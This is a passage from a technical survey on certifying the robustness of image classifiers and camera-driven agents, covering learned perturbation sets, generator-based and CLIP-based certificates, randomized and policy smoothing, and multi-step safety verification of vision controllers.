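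As with rotation, the guarantee starts from the original image, but in use the classifier receives only the altered one. Adding random codes to the altered image would work only if applying two learned alterations in a row were equivalent to applying a single one, and the training described here does not enforce that.

### Does the set fit real changes?

Wong and Kolter require two properties of a learned set and measure both on test pairs.

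- *Necessary subset.* For a real pair, the set contains an image within distance δ of the real altered image. The test searches the ball of codes for the closest match, for example with PGD.
- *Sufficient likelihood.* The real altered image has at least a stated probability density when codes come from the prior, cut off at radius ε. The test draws random codes and measures how far the resulting images are from the real one on average.

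A worst-case guarantee needs the subset property, while training on random samples from the set needs the likelihood property. Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained autoencoder has both. If the reconstruction error and the penalty are below certain thresholds, some code within a computable radius reproduces the altered image to within a computable error. The theorem assumes that these thresholds are met, so it guarantees nothing for a new pair, on which the autoencoder may do worse.

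On CIFAR-10 test images with twelve kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption, the closest generated match to the real corrupted image had an average error of 0.005, compared with 0.029 for images generated from random codes. For real scenes photographed under 25 kinds of lighting, the errors were 0.006 and 0.049. Suppose these are mean squared errors per colour value, since Wong and Kolter give mean squared error as an example of a distance. A typical colour value in a CIFAR-10 image is then off by 0.07, or 18 brightness levels, and the whole image is off by an L_2 distance of about 3.9. A certificate for the generated image would then have to include a very large pixel ball around it to cover the real image.

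The learned set was useful for training. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, including on three kinds of corruption not used in training. The last two columns give accuracy against an attack that searches the ball of codes, so they are not certified accuracies.

| Training | Unaltered images | Unseen corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
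| On corrupted images | 90.6% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Adversarial, L_2 ball of pixels | 90.8% | 82.8% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The lighting task, labelling the materials in a picture, was harder. Compared with training directly on the differently lit photographs, adversarial training on the learned set raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 27.1% to 35.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary lighting changes from 45.2% to 41.7%.

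### Exact proofs along a line

A straight line between two codes is much easier to verify than a ball, because a ReLU network maps it to a connected path of straight segments, which is still one-dimensional. For example, the two-neuron network used earlier to explain bound propagation has margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1. As the input moves in a straight line from (1, 2) to (1, −2), the second neuron becomes active at (1, 1) and the first becomes inactive at (1, −1). These two points divide the line into three pieces, and the network is linear on each.

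The margin is 4 at the start of the line, 3 at the first bend, −1 at the second bend and −2 at the end. It therefore reaches zero at (1, −0.5), and the prediction stays the same on exactly the first 62.5% of the line.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, apply this idea to a line of codes that passes through a generator and then a classifier. The generator can bend the line into so many pieces that the computer runs out of memory. Their verifier, ApproxLine, therefore replaces groups of short pieces with boxes and propagates the boxes as intervals. This loses some precision but still covers every point of the line. Methods based on convex sets fail here because they must also cover the average of the two end images, the problem Mohapatra and colleagues identified for rotation.

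In one test, the line ran between the codes of a celebrity's face and its mirror image, so the images along it showed the head turning. ApproxLine proved that a detector's answers for 32 of 40 attributes, such as baldness, stayed correct along the whole line. On a line that added a moustache, it proved this for 30 of the 40. The detector's answer for "no beard" was correct on at least 83.522% and at most 83.528% of that line.

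Over 100 pairs of faces, the upper and lower bounds were less than 0.2 percentage points apart on average and took under 30 seconds to compute, for networks with almost 100,000 neurons in total. These percentages are shares of a line of codes, and a real camera may produce images from some parts of that line far more often than from others. Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021) published the verifier as GenProve in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*.

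### One direction for each kind of change

Moving in a straight line between the codes of two images may change more than the user intended. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, point out that a face may change gender between two head positions, and that the images between a picture and a copy rotated by 30° may include one rotated by 90°. Their framework, GCERT, retrains the generator so that each kind of change has its own direction in the space of codes.

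GCERT finds these directions from the Jacobian J of the generator, the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each coordinate of the code. It splits JᵀJ into a main part and noise, then uses a singular value decomposition of the main part to get perpendicular directions. This gave about 35 directions for large photographs of faces. To change only the eyes, GCERT keeps the part of a direction that leaves the other pixels unchanged.

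An extra term in the training loss makes each change gradual by pulling intermediate images towards a mix of the two end images. By itself, this term would favour a cross-fade, with two half-bright lines instead of one moving line, so the generator's ordinary training has to keep the images realistic.

For weather, GCERT uses a generator with an extra input for the strength of the rain or fog. The generator learns from separate collections of photographs in good and bad weather, so nobody has to photograph the same scene twice. Yuan and colleagues used 500 dashboard photographs to test a network that predicts steering angles. The table shows how often GCERT proved that the network's decision stayed the same up to a given strength, on a scale from 0 to 1.

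| Weather | Up to 0.2 | Up to 0.5 | Up to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

The verifier in this test was incomplete, so loose bounds may explain some of the failures. On MNIST, Yuan and colleagues used an exact verifier, which took less than four seconds per image. The average rotation tolerated rose from 41° for a network with three fully connected layers to 90° for a six-layer network trained on transformed digits.

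Yuan and colleagues also compared GCERT's pixel ranges with DeepG's. For rotations of up to 30°, the average gap between a pixel's lower and upper bounds was 0.075 with GCERT and 0.120 with DeepG. DeepG's ranges have to cover every rotation that the formula defines, but GCERT's cover only the images its generator produces, so GCERT's ranges could be narrower partly because the generator misses some rotated images.

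The tests of the generator do not rule this out, because they checked only how the position, size and angle of a rectangle drawn around each digit changed. All 10,000 checks for each transformation passed, but a digit with the wrong pixels can still pass if its rectangle is correct.

### Changes described in words

A generator needs training images for every kind of change. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of phrases instead. It uses CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors of length 1 in a shared space. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the phrase, such as "a photo of a gyoza", whose vector has the largest inner product with the image's vector.

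The method defines a change in three steps.

1. It takes two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of a triangular gyoza". Their vectors span a plane.
2. It splits the image's vector into a part inside this plane and a part perpendicular to it.
3. It rotates the part inside the plane towards the second prompt and leaves the perpendicular part alone. The angle φ measures the extent of the change, and either the second prompt or a reference photograph sets the end point.

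The margin between two classes is then A cos φ + B sin φ + C, where A, B and C depend only on the vectors. Setting the margin to zero and solving for φ gives every angle at which one class can overtake the other. Sorting the solutions for all pairs of classes divides the range exactly into intervals with a constant prediction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prediction for one photograph of gyoza changed to samosa at 0.77 on the way to "triangular", and to dumplings at 0.63 on the way to "soft".

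The calculation is fast because CLIP processes only the original photograph. The certificate therefore applies to shifted versions of that photograph's vector, and an actual photograph of a triangular gyoza may have a different vector.

Yang and colleagues allow for this mismatch with a budget δ. If the real vector is within δ of the predicted one, the class is certain wherever its margin over each rival exceeds δ times the distance between the two class vectors. For example, if A = 0.05, B = −0.10, C = 0.04 and the class vectors are 0.63 apart, the prediction holds up to 47.5° without a budget, but only up to 31° with δ = 0.05.

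The budget δ has to stay below 1, because the margin can never exceed the distance between the class vectors. Yang and colleagues define δ as the largest distance between an image's vector and that of a matching text. This distance is below 1 only if the inner product of the two vectors is above 0.5. CLIP typically gives matching images and captions an inner product of about 0.3, so the method would certify nothing under that definition. In practice, the relevant distance is between the predicted vector and the vector of a real altered photograph. Yang and colleagues tried several values of δ but did not estimate this distance.

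They did check in several ways whether a direction represents what its prompt describes. Synonyms and different sentence templates gave similar vectors, though alternative names for a category gave more varied ones. They also tested whether prompts that are similar according to CLIP rank similarly for an image. In every group of attributes, such as colours or materials, the rankings agreed almost perfectly for some images but less closely for others.

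The main check used sequences of images that show a gradual change. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve through the vectors of each sequence and computed the share of the curve on which the class stays the same. They compared this share with the share computed from the prompts. The table gives the average difference in percentage points for some of the tests. The comparison method, ExactLine, blends two images pixel by pixel.

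| Images and change | ExactLine | Prompt sets the end point | Photograph sets the end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated flowers, shape | 19.3 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Generated food, colour | 9.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Real cars, viewpoint | 31.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Real human actions, viewpoint | 30.1 | 14.1 | 4.0 |
| Real aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Real aircraft, background | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |

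Prompts usually came closer to the image sequences than pixel blending did, but they did worse for food colour, aircraft background and the style of everyday objects. For aircraft seen from different viewpoints, the share was wrong by about 27 points, which is too inaccurate to rely on. Several tests had a difference of zero, which is among the best results but is weak evidence, because it can happen when the class never changes along the sequence.

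The real sequences also depend on the model, because CLIP ranked groups of images by their similarity to each prompt and people then picked images from the top groups. If CLIP encodes a word wrongly, its ranking will tend to be wrong in the same way. Yang and colleagues state that their certificates are not guarantees against arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical use.

### What the generator leaves out

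A certificate through a generator g proves that the classifier gives the same answer on g(z, x) for every code z in some region. It covers real rain only if every rainy view of the scene is one of these images, or close enough to one that the difference does not change the answer. Analysing the generator and the classifier cannot prove this, because it also depends on the weather and the camera.

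Yuan and colleagues argue that GCERT's set includes every altered image, because a missing image would mean that two different codes produce the same image, which their continuity condition rules out. They also give a proof that their extra training term guarantees this condition. But an image that the generator cannot produce has no code, so the set can miss it without violating the condition.

Yuan and colleagues accept that GCERT cannot certify changes that its generator never saw in training. They reply that other certificates don't cover unstated changes either, and that a few dozen images are enough to add a new kind of change. An L_p ball does leave out most rotations, but anyone can check whether an image lies in it. Checking whether an image lies in a learned set requires searching over codes, and the search may miss a match. An attacker also has reason to look for changes that the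 generator leaves out.

A learned set can also contain too much, such as the driving scenes with missing pedestrians that the SHIFT attack generated.

One reply to the coverage objection is to test the generator on new pairs, as Wong and Kolter did. Their average error isn't enough for a guarantee, because it can be low even if the generator misses a few images completely. A stricter test would count the real altered images that are covered. If the classifier's certificate also allows an L_2 change of up to ρ around every generated image, an altered image is covered when some generated image lies within ρ of it. A search can fail to find such an image even when one exists, so the count can only understate the coverage.

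Such a count gives a statistical bound. If all of 1,000 independent test pairs are covered, then with 95% confidence at least 99.7% of new pairs from the same source are covered. With ten failures, the bound falls to 98.3%. But frames from one drive share the same weather and camera, so they aren't independent. If the 1,000 frames came from ten drives, the sample is ten fully covered drives, and with the same confidence we can conclude only that at least 74% of new drives would be fully covered.

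Developers with these test pairs could also count the classifier's mistakes on the altered images, which gives a statistical guarantee without any generator. The certificate adds protection when the worst case within the set matters, for example when an attacker can choose among the alterations. Neither approach covers kinds of weather missing from the test images.

Another reply is to replace the learned generator with a known renderer, a program that computes the image from the camera's position and a model of the scene. Its parameters are physical quantities, such as distances and angles, that an engineer can measure and limit. Abstract rendering computes bounds on such a program's images over a range of camera poses. The aircraft-taxiing study uses a learned image generator, so the coverage objection applies to it.

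A renderer still needs the right shapes, surfaces and lights, and its images will differ somewhat from the camera's. For a change of viewpoint in a well-measured room, a small L_p ball around the rendered pixels might cover the difference. Rain, dirt and wear are much harder to model with a renderer, so a learned set may be the only practical option for them.

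## What must change before a classifier's certificate can protect an agent?

A classifier's certificate usually concerns one prediction about a clean test image and can take minutes to compute. An agent must act on every image it receives, including altered ones, and each action affects what it sees next. Its certificates must therefore lead to an action, cover an original image that the agent never sees, stay reliable over thousands of decisions and be computed before the agent must act. These problems all have partial remedies. For changes in brightness, a small modification of policy smoothing gives a lower bound on the probability that a whole episode succeeds.

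### Choosing an action when the evidence is weak

With 100 samples, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images. At that rate, an agent making ten decisions a second would abstain more than once a second on average. It could stop or hand control to a person, but on a motorway stopping may be the worst action it could take.

Everett and colleagues point out that classification normally treats all wrong classes as equally bad, while one wrong action can be much worse than another. Their method, CARRL, therefore compares actions by the lower bounds on their Q-values.

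| Action | Lowest Q-value | Highest Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 3 | 7 |
| Slow down | 3.5 | 4.5 |

CARRL slows down, because 3.5 is the higher of the two lower bounds. The best action for the true brightness is worth at most 7, so slowing down loses at most 7 − 3.5 = 3.5.

This rule makes the worst outcome as good as possible, but it does not minimise how much the robot could lose compared with taking the other action. If the robot kept going, it would lose at most 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 compared with slowing down. The cautious rule makes sense if a value of 3 means a likely collision, but keeping going may be better if it only means a late arrival.

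Both losses are overestimates if the two Q-values depend on the brightness in similar ways. Suppose the brightness offset b lies between −0.1 and 0.1, keeping going is worth 5 + 20b, and slowing down is worth 4 + 5b. These formulas give the ranges in the table. But the value of keeping going minus that of slowing down is 1 + 15b, which lies between −0.5 and 2.5, so slowing down loses at most 2.5 and keeping going at most 0.5. A verifier can find these smaller limits by bounding the difference between the two Q-values directly, just as it bounds a classifier's margin.

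Everett and colleagues also propose a rule that subtracts from each action's lower bound a penalty proportional to the width of that action's range. A large penalty makes the agent choose whichever action depends least on the observation, even if it is a poor one. When a network outputs a score for each action instead of a Q-value, their agent chooses the action with the highest guaranteed score. These scores don't measure reward, so the bounds no longer limit how much reward the agent loses.

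Too much caution can undermine the certificate. Everett and colleagues suggest that very cautious actions may take an agent into situations unlike those in its training, where its Q-values are less reliable.

### Working back from the altered image

Let S(x) be the set of all altered versions of an image x. An agent that receives an image y needs a certificate for every x whose S(x) contains y. If S(x) is an L_p ball around x, these possible originals form a ball of the same size around y.

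Interpolation breaks this symmetry. Suppose the camera may have moved up to half a pixel left or right, and the agent receives two neighbouring columns of brightness 0.5. The original may have been a white line in the left column, a white line in the right column, or the same two grey columns. No shift of the received image within that limit produces a single white line, so a certificate covering all those shifts would leave out two of the three possible originals.

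A black spot on the lens causes a larger mismatch. On an 84 by 84 image, a black square of 12 by 12 pixels fits in 5,329 positions, so each original has at most that many altered versions. But if an image has a visible black square, each of the square's 144 pixels could originally have had any of 256 grey levels. That gives about 10³⁴⁷ possible originals, some of which may contain a pedestrian. As explained earlier, the patch defences based on strips and masks avoid this mismatch by letting the patch have any content.

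For rotation, Fischer and colleagues compute an interval for each pixel of the original image. In their worked example, the angle lies between 23° and 26°, and the received pixels show that one pixel of the original digit had a value between 0.73 and 1. An agent could pass such intervals to CARRL's bounds on the Q-values, but Fischer and colleagues did not try this, and separate pixel intervals may be too loose to give useful Q-value ranges. On rotated MNIST images, the analysis of possible originals took only 0.26 seconds of the 25 needed per certificate, and the votes took the rest. For shifts, the analysis took 14 seconds.

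Another option is to estimate the interpolation error in advance from a sample of images and choose a limit that holds for nearly all of them. The certificate for a received image is then valid unless its original is one of the exceptions. Fischer and colleagues tested this on 100 MNIST digits that an attack had rotated by up to 30°. For 91 of them, they certified that the original had the same class, and that class was correct. On ImageNet, raising the share of images within the limit from 75% to 99% reduced the certified accuracy at 30° from 12% to 6%. Both figures hold only against randomly chosen angles.

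A 1% exception rate matters more to an agent than to a classifier. About ten in every 1,000 frames would be exceptions if the agent's frames resemble the sample. They may not, because the agent's actions determine which images it sees.

Sometimes the agent can avoid the problem by undoing the change before any interpolation. Everett and colleagues therefore had CARRL move the ball in the full-size Pong frames.

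### Adding up the chances of error

Each smoothing certificate has a small chance of being false, usually at most 0.001. If false certificates occurred independently with this probability, the chance of at least one over 1,000 steps would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The actions might still be right, but nobody could rely on the certificates to all hold for the whole episode.

To keep the total chance of an error below 1%, the agent can allow a chance of 0.00001 at each step. This works even if the errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual chances. It also works when earlier actions influence later observations, provided that the agent draws new noise at every step.

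Meeting the stricter limit takes few extra samples. If all n noisy copies give the same answer, the lower confidence bound on that answer's probability is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. The table shows how many copies must agree for a given radius, in units of the noise's standard deviation σ.

| Certified radius | Copies needed, error 0.001 | Copies needed, error 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
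| Just above 0 | 10 | 17 |
| 1σ | 40 | 67 |
| 2σ | 301 | 501 |
| 3σ | 5,114 | 8,523 |

For the same radius, the agent needs about two-thirds more samples at each step. The number of steps adds far more computation. An episode of 1,000 steps with the usual 100,000 samples each takes 100 million runs of the network, and the stricter limit raises this to about 167 million.

Fischer and colleagues divide the permitted error in this way within a single decision. They allow an error of 0.000025 for the vote at each of their 200 random angles, so the 200 votes together use half of the 1% allowed for the whole certificate.

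Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that voting also requires the network's answer for each noisy copy not to depend on the copies before it. Their example is a classifier that returns class 0 for the first million calls and class 1 afterwards. Many agents have a memory that changes with each input, so a voting agent must reset its memory to the same state before processing each copy.

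Bound propagation has no sampling error to accumulate. Policy smoothing does have sampling error, but it estimates the return only once, from complete episodes. Its confidence level applies to that one estimate, so it does not depend on how many steps an episode has or how many episodes the agent later plays under the same conditions.

### A lower bound for changes in brightness

Kumar and colleagues add separate noise to every coordinate of an observation, but their theorem also holds when the noise is a single random number per frame. What follows is derived from that theorem, not from experiments.

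1. At step t, the attacker adds an offset bₜ to every pixel. The squares of all the offsets in an episode add up to at most B².
2. The agent adds its own offset βₜ to every pixel of the image it receives. It draws βₜ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. The network therefore sees the original image with bₜ + βₜ added to every pixel, and it chooses an action.

If an episode succeeds with probability at least p without an attack, it succeeds with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) under any such attack. The theorem allows the attack and the noise to have any number of coordinates, including one. The environment and agent may use the sum of the attack and the noise in any way, such as adding it to every pixel. The theorem's other conditions hold if the agent draws each βₜ independently, the episode has finite length, and the attacker chooses bₜ without knowing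 βₜ.

With p = 0.95, σ = 0.2 and B = 0.2, the guaranteed probability is Φ(1.645 − 1), or about 0.74. Establishing p = 0.95 with 95% confidence requires the noisy agent to succeed in about 95.4% of 10,000 test episodes.

Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the budget covers the whole episode. If an episode lasts 100 steps and every frame has the same offset b, the squared offsets add up to 100b², so b can be at most 0.02, or about five of 255 brightness levels. With the same σ, pixel noise on an image of 84 by 84 pixels would cover an offset of only 0.00024.

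The limit of 0.02 is low because the bound must hold for every possible policy. A policy could average the brightness of 100 frames, which would reduce the random part by a factor of ten. It could then detect an offset of 0.02 as easily as one of 0.2 in a single frame, and it might react badly.

If the designer knows that the offset stays constant during an episode, the agent can draw one β at the start and add it to every frame. Averaging then no longer helps separate the offset from the noise. The theorem applies to the whole episode as a single step, and the same guarantee of 0.74 covers a constant offset of up to 0.2.

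| How often the offset can change | When the agent draws new noise | Largest constant offset over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | At every step | 0.02 |
| At every tenth step, at known times | At the same times | 0.063 |
| Never during an episode | Once per episode | 0.2 |

The last row needs the stronger assumption that the attacker cannot change the offset during the episode. Otherwise, the attacker might infer β from the agent's behaviour and then choose the most damaging change. A success rate of 95% is also harder to reach with a single draw, because an unlucky β lasts for the whole episode. If the agent succeeds if and only if the total offset stays within a certain limit in either direction, that limit has to be at least 0.39.

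Like the classifier's brightness certificate, this one fails if the camera clips any pixel. Every pixel in the image of the white line is black or white, so any change in brightness would clip some of them. The proof also fails if the camera adjusts its exposure, because that doesn't add the same amount to every pixel.

An agent that uses its last four frames must keep each random offset with its frame, as Kumar and colleagues do with pixel noise. If the agent drew new offsets for all four frames at every step, each attacked frame would appear four times with independent noise, which would double the attacker's effective budget and reduce the guarantee from 0.74 to 0.36. Adding one shared offset to all four frames would fail if the attacker changed the brightness between frames, because shared noise can't hide those differences.

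Better training could raise the guarantee by raising p. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, report that with policy smoothing the certified return drops rapidly to zero as the attacker's budget grows. Their method trains a Q-network to have a larger certified radius at individual steps, while a second, conventionally trained network guides its choice of actions. They report certified returns up to twice those of earlier training methods. They designed CAMP for separate noise on each coordinate, so its benefit for brightness would have to be tested separately.

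### Meeting the deadline

An agent that acts ten times a second has 0.1 seconds for each decision. The table gives published times, measured on different computers, and the distance a car travels at 50 km/h in each.

| Method and task | Time per input | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| CARRL, cartpole | 0.00068 s | 1 cm |
| CARRL, collision avoidance | 0.00185 s | 3 cm |
| CGT and FGV, steering angle under rotation | 0.11 s | 1.5 m |
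| PatchCleanser, ImageNet | 0.67 s | 9 m |
| Super-DeepG, rotation on CIFAR-10 | 1.9 s | 26 m |
| Fischer and colleagues, rotation of a received MNIST image | 25 s | 350 m |
| Cohen and colleagues, pixel noise on ImageNet | 110 s | 1.5 km |

CARRL is fast partly because its networks are tiny. Its cartpole network has two layers of four neurons and takes 0.24 milliseconds to run without the bounds. Everett and colleagues expect the method to run in real time on larger networks, because the computing time of Fast-Lin grows in proportion to network size. But a bound that is quick to compute can still be too loose to use on a large network.

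A smoothing agent can save time by accepting a smaller radius. According to the earlier table, 67 unanimous copies are enough for a radius of 1σ, even at the stricter error limit. Cohen and colleagues' network processed 100 copies in 0.15 seconds, so 67 would take about 0.1 seconds, plus the time to process the few separate copies used to guess the top answer. The agent can also process the copies in parallel on many processors.

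Voting can still help without a certificate. In one test, Fischer and colleagues classified each image by a vote over 1,000 randomly rotated copies but ignored interpolation error, so the result had no valid proof. Against rotations of up to 30° on CIFAR-10, voting raised accuracy from 26% to 85% and took about one second per image. The attack had chosen its angles to fool the undefended network, so an attack aimed at the vote might reduce accuracy further.

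Policy smoothing largely avoids the deadline, because it needs only one run of the network per decision once the test episodes are finished.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". One reason is that an adversarial example can itself have a certificate. A certified radius shows how far a received image can change without changing the prediction, but not whether the prediction is correct or whether someone has already altered the image. They also describe a useless classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class for 75% of noisy copies, which gives every image a radius of 0.67σ.

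This is correct, but certificates are still useful. If the attacker stayed within the stated set and the certificate covers every possible original, the altered image receives the same answer as the original. With such a certificate, a wrong answer means either the attack went beyond the set or the model would have been wrong anyway. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant against an attacker within the certified limit. For an agent, the equivalent of a wrong prediction is a wrong Q-value.

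The set of errors that a certificate covers may not match the attack. Cullen and colleagues show how much protection is lost when the certificate and the attacker use different norms. In d dimensions, an L_2 radius of r guarantees an L_∞ radius of only r/√d. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an L_2 radius of 1 covers a change of only about two-thirds of a brightness level in every colour value.

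The structured certificates described earlier reduce this mismatch, but each covers only its own set of errors. A robot with certificates for brightness and rotation may still fail when the camera is out of focus, and an attacker needs only one kind of change that no certificate covers. Cullen and colleagues propose combining several certificates and weighing the extra protection against the extra computation.

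Certificates can help attackers by showing how far away the nearest input that changes the classifier's answer might be, so only trusted users should see them. Hiding a certificate gives limited protection, however, since an attacker with a copy of the model can compute it. The information doesn't help an attacker whose changes to the input must stay within a valid certified radius.

They worry mainly that users will trust the word "guarantee" and neglect other precautions. They agree that any improvement in robustness makes a model more secure, even if the protection is incomplete, but expect the false sense of security to outweigh the benefit. They also reject the defence that certificates are still meant for technical users, because other people in a company may misunderstand the results. Their argument depends on a prediction about how people will behave, which they support mainly by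 comparison with privacy guarantees. It is a stronger argument for stating the perturbation set clearly than for abandoning certificates.

Even a correctly stated certificate can be false because computers round numbers. Voráček and Hein built a classifier for one pixel that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result exactly equals the input. In exact arithmetic it would always return class 1. On a computer, it does so for practically all noisy copies of a pixel with value 210/255, but for only 46% of noisy copies of a black pixel. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 therefore certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the smoothed classifier gave the black pixel, only 0.82 away, the other class.

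The same trick works on whole images. Voráček and Hein describe a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at an L_2 radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes. Yet each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company that knew the test images could use this method to pass an official test.

They also provide a corrected procedure that adds almost no computing time for images with a fixed number of brightness levels. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as the standard procedure, so they found no sign that rounding had noticeably distorted those results. Rounding can also make bound propagation produce false certificates, but a verifier can include the rounding errors in its bounds, and many already do.

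The brightness certificate derived above needs a similar correction because the agent adds a random offset to each image. If the camera records whole brightness levels and the attack changes them by a whole number, the agent can round its offset to a whole number too. Rounding the offset before or after adding the attack's change gives the same total, so the theorem still applies, and adding whole numbers causes no rounding error. The random-number generator must still produce each rounded offset with the correct probability.

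## Can the safety of a camera-driven controller be proved over many steps?

Researchers have proved that camera-driven controllers are safe over multiple steps, but only for small simulated tasks, over short runs, and for images that a model of the camera can produce. The proof follows the closed loop, in which each action changes the next camera image. A verifier starts from a set of possible states and repeats three computations.

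1. It bounds every image that the camera could take from those states.
2. It bounds every action that the controller could choose on seeing those images.
3. It uses the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action, to bound every state that could follow.

The last set becomes the starting set for the next round. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, no run of that length from the original starting set can be unsafe. If one does, the system may still be safe, because the bounds usually include states that it can't reach.

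Suppose a cart has to stay within 2 metres of the middle of a track. At each step, the controller moves the cart halfway back to the middle, with an error of up to 0.1 metres because of the camera. If the cart is x metres from the middle, its next position is within 0.1 metres of 0.5x. A verifier that bounds the position and the movement separately would wrongly include cases where a cart 1 metre to the right of the middle moves further right.

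| Step | Largest distance, position and movement linked | Largest distance, bounded separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.6 m | 1.6 m |
| 2 | 0.4 m | 2.5 m |
| 3 | 0.3 m | 3.85 m |

The cart is safe, but the separate bounds fail to prove it after the first step. Small losses of precision matter more for a controller than for a classifier, because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate.

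### Why safety has to refer to the true state

In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) argue that nobody can usefully define safety over raw images. A minimum distance between two cars is easy to write down, but defining it over images would require listing every pixel pattern that shows the cars too close together.

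They also object to certificates for reward because a good return can hide unsafe events, as in the collision-avoidance task described earlier. In their simulated highway task, the agent earns 0.5 for high speed and loses 1 for an unsafe state, meaning a collision or a distance of less than one unit from another vehicle. If the agent collects the speed reward at every step, two fast steps offset one unsafe state.

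The policy uses one network to predict the positions of nearby vehicles from the image and another to choose an action from those positions. The simulator supplies the true positions during training. The certification algorithm, TASC, then searches a tree of possible runs from a known starting state.

1. It bounds the predicted positions over an L_p ball of radius ε around the image.
2. It bounds the Q-values over those positions and keeps every action that could have the highest one.
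3. It simulates each of these actions, checks whether the true state is unsafe, and continues from the new state for 5, 10 or 15 steps.

If the whole tree is safe, TASC tries a larger ε. It outputs the largest value that passed. CROP searches for a lower bound on the return in a similar way, but TASC checks each node for physical safety.

With a horizon of 10 steps, TASC explored fewer than 0.01% of the possible nodes. This small share doesn't by itself show that the perturbations left the agent few choices, because the search also stops at the first unsafe state. As with classifiers, the training method mattered. Neither ordinary nor plain adversarial training gave meaningful certificates. The best balance of reward and certified safety came from combining RADIAL's loss with a penalty on the worst predicted positions.

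Wu and colleagues tested only L_p balls, but their soundness proof requires only that the second step never omits a possible action, so pixel bounds for rotation or brightness could replace the ball. The simulator provides the unaltered image at every node, so the verifier wouldn't have to work back from an altered one. The result would still cover only one starting state at a time, in a simulator without random events.

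### Bounding each object separately

Estornell and colleagues use the geometric certificates from supervised learning to cover a whole range of starting states. One of their tasks is Acrobot, in which the agent swings up two linked arms. The first arm's image rotates by its joint angle θ₁. The second arm's image rotates by θ₂ and shifts with the end of the first arm by (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the first arm's length in pixels.

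Someone first has to divide the scene into objects and give each one a mask that marks its pixels, but only once per environment. The verifier then bounds one step of the loop as follows.

1. It turns the range of states into ranges of angles and shifts for each object.
2. It runs DeepG on each object's picture and on its mask, which gives every value a lower and an upper line in terms of the angles and shifts.
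3. It blends the objects into one image with bounds on every pixel.
4. It uses CROWN to carry these bounds through the controller to a range of actions.
5. It combines the actions with the range of states and bounds the next state.

For two objects, the blended image is

Y₀(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) + a₁Y₁(1 − a₂) + a₂Y₂,

where Y₀ is the background, and Yᵢ and aᵢ are the picture and mask of object i after its movement. A mask value of 1 means that the object covers the pixel. If the background is white (1) and both arms are black (0), only the first term remains. With a₁ between 0 and 0.5 and a₂ between 0 and 0.2, the pixel lies between 0.4 and 1.

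The formula multiplies uncertain quantities, so linear bounds can't represent it exactly. CROWN bounds each product above and below with linear functions. It normally derives all its bounds itself, but for image transformations these can be too loose to be useful and need too much memory. Estornell and colleagues therefore modified CROWN to start from DeepG's linear bounds.

The controllers for Acrobot, CartPole and Pendulum are six-layer fully connected networks that act on colour images. They were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. The table shows how many seconds the verifier needed to bound the observation.

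| Task | 25 × 25 pixels | 50 × 50 pixels | 100 × 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.36 | 1.13 | 4.32 |
| CartPole | 4.83 | 5.96 | 17.28 |
| Acrobot | 4.92 | 6.03 | 26.20 |

These times are acceptable because the verifier runs before the agent is in use. But they grow with the range of states, because DeepG takes longer to correct its lines over a wider interval.

The bounds remained informative for several steps. For CartPole and Acrobot, earlier methods could not bound even one step under geometric transformations. The slack, measured as the gap between the computed bound and the most extreme sampled state, grew with every step. It grew fastest for Acrobot with the largest images, which may be due to the image size or to the controller, since each image size had its own controller. Sampling can miss extreme states, so the true slack may be smaller than measured.

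The last step of the procedure is probably one reason the bounds are loose. The published algorithm gives the dynamics a range of states and a range of actions without specifying which actions go with which states, as in the right-hand column of the cart example. Estornell and colleagues expect tighter results from bounding several steps at once or from splitting the range of states.

Unlike the certificates for rotated or darkened photographs, theirs covers uncertainty about where the system starts. It assumes the camera makes no errors, so the state exactly determines the image. Modelling a tilted camera would require an extra angle that doesn't depend on the state. DeepG can handle such an angle, and brightness changes too, but the paper doesn't test either in the control loop.

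The method needs a known model of the dynamics and a scene that separates into objects with simple movements, such as a pole on a plain background but not a crowded street. The paper recommends the method for agents trained in simulation and does not settle whether it would work with a real camera.

### Other models of what the camera sees

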